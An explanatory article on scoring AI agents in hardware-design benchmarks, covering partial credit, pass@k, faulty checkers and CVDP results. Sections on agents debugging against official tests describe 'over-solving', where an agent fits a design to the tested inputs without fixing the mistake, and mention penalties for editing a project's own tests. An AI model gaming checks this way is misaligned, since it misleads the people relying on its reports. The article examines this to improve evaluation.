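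One objection is that the number of failed tests depends on how many tests involve a fault. The Claude Opus 5.5 design that mishandled one broadcast address in ChiProgramBench's Ethernet circuit still passed 85% of the 169 test cases. A GPT-6-Astra design for the same circuit didn't answer one kind of address request but failed only two cases, passing 99%. The difference reflects how many tests Gou and colleagues wrote for each special case, and doesn't show which design would be easier to repair.

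A small fault can also reduce the score to zero. Two designs for another ChiProgramBench circuit never raised the signal that marks a result as valid, so the receiver could not accept any results. Of the benchmark's 648 attempts, 25 scored above 99% without passing every test. The average partial score can rank models differently from pass@1. In the black-box setting, with each test weighted by its length, GPT-6-Astra averaged 75.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.6%, but Opus had 21 full passes and Astra had 20.

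Easy tests can inflate a score too. *Beyond Binary* (2026) found that partial credit on programming problems comes disproportionately from tests that are already easy for models. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild software from a working copy, reports the share of tests passed only to compare models. It warns that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and that this share isn't a reliable measure of how much of a program works.

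Some tests pass before a model changes any code, and they still count towards its score. This affected the small SWE-bench test by Jiang and colleagues, in which Claude Code passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one of five tasks. All five were repairs to Astropy, an astronomy library, and Claude Code could edit files but couldn't run tests. The original code already passed many of the hidden tests, which were included to check that a repair didn't break anything. The unchanged code's score can be calculated from the results for each task.

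| Way of scoring the five tasks | Claude Code | Unchanged code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tests passed, averaged over tasks | 80% | 93% |
| Share of all tests passed, all tasks pooled | 97% | 99% |
| Share of initially failing tests fixed | 20% | 0% |
| Share of tasks solved | 20% | 0% |

Leaving the code unchanged would have scored 93%, compared with the agent's 80%, because the agent broke 12 tests that had passed before. Pooling the tests raises both scores, since one task supplies 646 of the 764 tests. One attempt at each of five tasks from a single project provides very little evidence of how good Claude Code is, but the results show how much the counting method can affect the score.

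### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is to count only the tests that failed at the start, as *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) does, giving each task equal weight. A separate check is still needed for anything the change has broken. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026), which has agents rebuild missing code, instead rescales the score:

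```text
score = (tests passed − tests passed with no code written)
      / (tests passed by the original − tests passed with no code written)
```

It then limits the result to between 0 and 1. A design scores 0 if it does no better than an empty one, and 1 if it matches the original.

Vrdoljak and colleagues also require unchanged code to score zero. They cap the score if a change lacks an essential property, and reduce it to zero if the change breaks certain rules, for example by editing the project's own tests. Without these limits, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher.

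Parts that depend on each other need a further correction, because a part might pass all its tests even though it relies on another that doesn't work. *WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting points "phantom credit" and limits each part's credit to that of the weakest part it depends on. For example, if one part passes 40% of its tests and another that needs it passes 100%, both get 40%, and the average falls from 70% to 40%.

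On 300 software tasks, this rule lowered scores by an average of 10.5 points. The size of that drop is uncertain because the published figures aren't fully consistent. A solved task should get full credit, so the average credit should be at least the share of tasks solved, but it is lower for 9 of the 16 combinations of model and agent software.

### Choosing a score for a design

A benchmark can test whether a model writes correct modules by giving each module its own task and reporting pass@1 for those tasks, as RealBench does. But a good module score doesn't imply a working system. In the seven-design study, MAGE passed most of the submodules but only one complete design.

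To test integration, a benchmark has to give the model correct modules and have it write only the top module that connects them. If the model writes everything, a failure of the complete circuit could come from a module or from a connection, and the percentage of system tests passed doesn't show which.

R@1 instead measures how much of a specification an attempt satisfies on average. It is most useful when the requirements matter separately, as with a list of security protections. Reports should also give the share of attempts that meet every requirement, because the average can be high even if no attempt meets them all.

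A corrected share of tests can show that one model's designs behave correctly in more of the tested situations than another's, but none of these scores measures how much work a failed design still needs. For example, the 18 failed cases for Kimi K3.1 Pro's FFT circuit could come from one wrong condition or from several unrelated mistakes. To measure the remaining work, someone has to repair the failures and record how much had to change.

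## Agents that simulate and repair, and what counts as one attempt

When Chen and colleagues tested Codex in 2021, an attempt was one completion that the model wrote without running the code. An agent can write a draft, simulate it, read the errors and rewrite the faulty parts, sometimes dozens of times, but only the design it finally submits counts towards its score.

Pass@1 is calculated the same way whether an agent writes one draft per session or fifty. If three of ten sessions end with a passing design, pass@1 is 30%. In ChiProgramBench, for example, Gou and colleagues count a session of up to six hours as one attempt, and the agent can simulate and synthesize any number of versions in that time.

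Agents have become common in chip design research. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 systems, of which one dates from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026.

### An agent that never sees the scoring tests

For *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate*, Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a harness that works from the written specification alone. A harness is the software around a language model, and it decides when to run a tool, ask for another design or stop.

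The harness compiles the language model's first design and allows up to two repairs for compiler errors. A separate scoring model then rates the design's correctness from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.80, the harness submits the design without simulating it. Otherwise, the language model writes a testbench from the specification, and the harness submits the design if it passes.

If the design fails, the harness can generate up to three more. It repairs the original once and has the model write one new design from scratch. The third is another new design if the original scored below 0.50, or another repair if it scored between 0.50 and 0.80. The harness skips this second repair if an earlier candidate already looks good enough. It then submits the highest-scoring design that passed the generated testbench, or the highest-scoring one overall if none passed. The official testbench runs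 only after this choice.

The table shows average pass@1 over three runs, before and after the harness did its work. The "first design" figures include any compiler repairs.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: first design | Submitted design | GPT-5.6 Sol: first design | Submitted design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval-human | 78.4% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| VerilogEval v2 | 75.2% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 93.1% |
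| RTLLM v2 | 74.0% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 86.7% |

With DeepSeek, the harness accepted 56.4% of the first VerilogEval designs without a testbench, and 96.0% of those passed the official tests. Raising the limit on extra designs from three to six increased pass@1 on VerilogEval v2 by only one point, to 83.3%, and extra designs can't help when the harness has already accepted a wrong one.

### An agent that debugs against the scoring tests

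ChipV-RTL, the agent system that Lyu and colleagues tested on RealBench's module tasks, divides a long specification into indexed paragraphs. A planning agent outlines the module, other agents fill in the parts using only the relevant paragraphs, and another agent merges the parts.

The system then simulates the merged module with RealBench's own testbench, which is also used to score the final module. If an output is wrong, the system traces the faulty signal back to the code that drives it, looks up the matching paragraphs and edits the code. It repeats this for up to ten rounds and stops as soon as the module passes.

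ChipV-RTL's score of 45.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about twice MAGE's, comes from one run per task, so its 95% Wilson interval is about 33% to 58%. The system's index and its debugging both mattered:

| Version of ChipV-RTL | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 45.0% |
| Without the index | 35.0% |
| Without the index or debugging | 20.0% |

Without those two parts, the system did about as well as the plain model. The 15-point gap between the last two rows combines the benefit of debugging with the benefit of having the official tests. Separating the two benefits would require a version that debugged with tests it wrote itself.

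### An agent with human help

Islam, Tabassum and Zheng (2026) measured how much help their system, VeriGraphi, needed to build four large designs. VeriGraphi reads a specification document (238 pages for the RISC-V processor) and turns it into a graph of modules, ports and connections. It then writes each module in pseudocode and in Verilog, recompiling until the syntax is valid, and uses the graph to connect the modules.

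A separate agent writes tests from the specification without looking at the Verilog. When a design fails simulation or synthesis, an engineer intervenes. The table compares VeriGraphi with an earlier system, Spec2RTL-Agent, which has no result for the processor.

| Design | Human fixes: VeriGraphi | Spec2RTL-Agent | Coding rounds per module: VeriGraphi | Spec2RTL-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-V processor | 2 | – | 1.11 | – |
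| HMAC (message authentication) | 0 | 3 | 1.14 | 9.52 |
| DSS (digital signatures) | 6 | 6 | 2.60 | 9.31 |
| AES encryption | 8 | 4 | 3.00 | 8.49 |

The processor passed all 183 tests. But Islam and colleagues count human fixes separately for each module and report only the highest count. If a design has ten modules and the reported figure is 2, the engineers could have made from 2 to 20 fixes.

The paper reports no pass@1, and its results can't be converted into one. The processor needed human fixes, so the agent would have failed on it unaided. HMAC needed none, but one success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed again. The counts of fixes and rounds are still useful to an engineer who plans to work with the agent, because they show roughly how much correction it needs.

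### How feedback turns one attempt into several

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of writing a correct design in each independent draft. An agent writes up to four drafts, checks each one and submits the first that passes. With a perfect checker, the agent fails only if all four drafts are wrong, which happens 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time, so it succeeds 59% of the time.

That 59% is the agent's pass@1, because the agent submits one design. It is also the model's pass@4, because the agent succeeds whenever any of four samples is correct. The scoring tests serve as the oracle that pass@k assumes. Without a checker, the agent would have to pick a draft at random and would succeed 20% of the time.

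Published scores already mix the two situations. In Pan and colleagues' table for VerilogEval v2, the COEVO system scores 97.5% with GPT-5.4-mini, which scores 66.8% on its own. Their own harness scores 93.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 90.3% on its own. COEVO scored higher with a weaker model, but it could compare its designs with the outputs of the benchmark's reference solution. It could also produce ten designs in each of up to ten generations, so access to the reference may explain only part of its lead.

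Repair attempts aren't independent, because each one uses the errors from the previous version. A message saying that an output arrived one cycle late can reveal the mistake and make the next version much more likely to be right. *ACE-RTL* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs the benchmark's test harness after every revision. On one set of specification tasks, its code-writing model solved 49.7% per sample and 52.6% in at least one of five samples, while the full agent solved 96.2%. The agent had a much larger budget and a second model to interpret the errors, but the small gain from five samples suggests that repeated sampling without feedback wouldn't have reached that rate.

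An agent can also get stuck repairing a bad design. Wang and colleagues compared restarting from scratch with continuing to repair in 18 cases where their agent, ChipArc, had stopped making progress. With the same budget, restarting solved 12 cases and further repair solved 5.

### When the checker is wrong

Now suppose that the checker accepts every correct design but also accepts a wrong one with probability a. If the model's chance per draft is p and the agent can write k drafts, then

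```text
chance that the checker rejects a draft:    R = (1 − p)(1 − a)

chance that the submitted design is right:  p · (1 − R^k) / (1 − R)
```

The table uses p = 20% and a = 10%. The last column shows the score if the same faulty checker also decides whether the submitted design passes.

| Drafts allowed | Right, with a perfect checker | Right, with the faulty checker | Reported as passing by the faulty checker |
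|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| 4 | 59% | 52% | 73% |
| 16 | 97% | 71% | 99% |

More drafts eventually bring the success rate close to 100% with a perfect checker, but never above about 71% with the faulty one, because the agent sometimes stops at a wrong design before it finds a right one. If the faulty checker also rejected a tenth of correct designs, and the agent submitted its last draft when none passed, the success rate with four drafts would fall from 52% to about 49%.

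Using the same faulty tests for feedback and scoring hides these mistakes. The reported score is 8 points too high with one draft and 21 points too high with four. If the drafts are independent, 29% of passing designs are wrong in both cases. An agent that reads the test results can raise that share by changing its design to fit the tested inputs without fixing the underlying mistake.

In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe their system HORIZON, which uses each benchmark's official tests to decide when to stop. It reached 100% on ChipBench, RTLLM, VerilogEval and nine groups of tasks from a newer benchmark, CVDP. The ChipBench figure counts one failed task as solved because the task's specification and tests disagree. On CVDP's code completion tasks, the pass rate rose from 3.2% after the first round to 100% after 82 rounds.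 They point out that the first-round figure isn't the model's own pass@1, because an agent that expects more rounds can leave work for later.

They call the danger "over-solving" and suggest giving agents useful error reports during repair while reserving separate tests for the final score. The reserved tests could use random inputs, an independent reference design or formal checks. SWE-bench already withholds its scoring tests until the agent has submitted its change.

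### CVDP and its 2026 results

CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems) is a set of 783 tasks written by hardware engineers. Its 13 categories include writing circuits, modifying them, fixing bugs and building testbenches. Some tasks give the model everything in one prompt, while agentic tasks provide a small project whose files the agent has to explore and edit.

Version 1.1.0 of CVDP came out on June 8, 2026. According to Si2, an industry group that is extending the benchmark, the release switched to stable versions of open-source design tools and added an initial setup for running Claude Code. It also added 100 tasks from more than 40 open-source projects, with larger problems and bugs inserted by hand. These changes make it easier to test different agents in the same way and reduce the chance that an agent can succeed by reading a single file.

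In November 2026, Wang and colleagues ran three agent systems on 92 of the agentic tasks, all using the model Kimi K3. Averaged over three runs, ChipArc passed 88.7 tasks (96%), ACE-RTL 83.3 (91%) and MAGE 80.7 (88%). ACE-RTL ran in a modified form without its specially trained model. ChipArc's agents could see results from the official tests but not the test code.

ChipArc also made one run on each of two other groups. The "agentic-heavy" tasks come from public projects with a median of 52 circuit files and about 17,000 lines. These tasks don't specify which files the agent should change.

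| CVDP tasks | Passed on the first draft | Passed at the end | Still passed after extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 single-prompt tasks | 182 (60%) | 286 (95%) | 275 (91%) |
| 75 agentic-heavy tasks | 36 (48%) | 73 (97%) | 64 (85%) |

On the agentic-heavy tasks, the score is twice as high if an attempt ends with the final design rather than the first draft. Another 15 tasks passed within the first five drafts, and the remaining 22 needed repairs.

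The last column comes from a search for wrong designs among the 448 that had passed the official tests. Wang and colleagues compared designs with a reference or a second solution where one was available, and reran most of the simulations with 40 different sets of random inputs. At least 31 designs were wrong. One network receiver flagged every valid packet as an error. A stopwatch failed on 21 of the 40 input sets, so it had passed the official run by luck. In a separate check, the CVDP tests detected only 74% of the small, deliberately introduced faults that changed a circuit's behaviour.

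They wrote the extra tests using errors they had found in ChipArc's designs, so the drop was guaranteed. The drop gives a minimum for the number of wrong designs, but it can't show whether ChipArc makes more such errors than other agents. The search also doesn't show how many errors came from repairing against the tests, since a first draft can pass by luck too.

### Why the final design may still be the right thing to score

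Engineers also work by simulating and repairing, and they rarely solve a complex circuit task in one attempt, as NVIDIA notes in an article about its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. An engineer who gives a task to an agent mainly cares whether the finished design works. A pass@1 that forbids simulation would measure a way of working that engineers don't use.

This is a good argument for letting agents run tools, but it doesn't settle whether they should see the scoring tests. Someone fixing a bug in an established project often has a full set of tests, while someone designing a new circuit may have only a specification, and writing good tests is a large part of the job. An agent that starts with a finished testbench skips that work. The harness by Pan and colleagues is closer to designing a new circuit, and ChipArc is closer to working on a project that already has tests.

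Access to tools alone doesn't guarantee a better score. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) gave models a compiler and a simulator for CVDP's agentic tasks, but no step ran the scoring tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 47.4% when it answered in one pass and 42.4% as a simple agent. Better instructions raised the agent's score to 47.6%. Kimi K2.5 fell from 34.1% to 21.7% as a simple agent, and 39% of its runs crashed. ChipArc's far higher scores came eight months later with a newer model, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to feedback from the official tests.

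Engineers also check a design in other ways after it passes simulation. In one of the CVDP tasks, ChipArc built an encryption accelerator that passed every official test. A formal tool then found that the circuit would ignore a new start signal if it arrived just after a calculation finished. The tests missed this because they always left a gap between the end of one calculation and the next start signal. An eight-line change fixed the fault.

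### What to report with an agent's score

The table sets out what a reader needs to know to interpret each system's result.

| System | What one attempt can include | Does it see the scoring tests' results? | Runs | Human fixes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' harness | A first design and up to three more | No | 3 | None | $0.00123 per task |
| ChipV-RTL | A merged design and up to 10 rounds of debugging | Yes | 1 | None | Tokens |
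| VeriGraphi | Repeated coding and fixes by engineers | Yes | 1 | Up to 8 on one module | $0.74 for the processor |
| ChipArc | Five drafts and 18 repairs, then a restart with the same limits | Yes | 3 | None | $1.19 per solved task |

The harness cost is for DeepSeek on VerilogEval v2, and ChipArc's row describes its main CVDP test. VeriGraphi's $0.74 covers reading the specification and writing the code, but not the engineers' time.

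A budget can limit designs, hours, dollars or model calls. *DVBench* (2026), in which agents write testbenches, allows 300 turns. GPT-6 Astra completed 20 of the benchmark's 95 tasks in Codex and 18 in Claude Code. A larger budget doesn't always help much. In the seven-design study, most of the systems remained unbuilt after 25 or more direct calls per design.

Repeated runs matter because an agent's score can vary a lot between runs. MAGE passed 76, 84 and 82 of the 92 CVDP tasks in its three runs, so a paper based on a single run could have reported a pass rate as low as 83% or as high as 91%.

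Deng and colleagues argue that pass@1 alone gives a misleading comparison between agents and plain models. They add an "agentic pass rate", the share of tasks solved in at least one of five runs. This is pass@5 with each run counted as one sample. Each ACE-RTL run can use five parallel processes with 30 rounds each, so across five runs a task counts as solved if any of up to 750 designs passes. Their results table omits pass@1 for agents because, they say, it equals the agentic pass rate. Over five runs, the two would be equal only if every run solved the same tasks. Someone who plans to run an agent once still needs to know the average share of tasks it solves per run.

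When people help the agent, the report should give the total number of human fixes and the share of designs that needed none. Otherwise, readers may credit the agent with an engineer's repairs.

Cost per solved task should include the money spent on failures, as ChipArc's does. Even then, the average can be much lower than the cost of each additional success. On ChipBench with DeepSeek-V3.2, ACE-RTL solved 29.3 of 43 tasks at $0.04 each, and ChipArc solved 33.7 at $0.16 each. ChipArc spent about $4 more in total to solve about four more tasks, so each additional success cost roughly a dollar.
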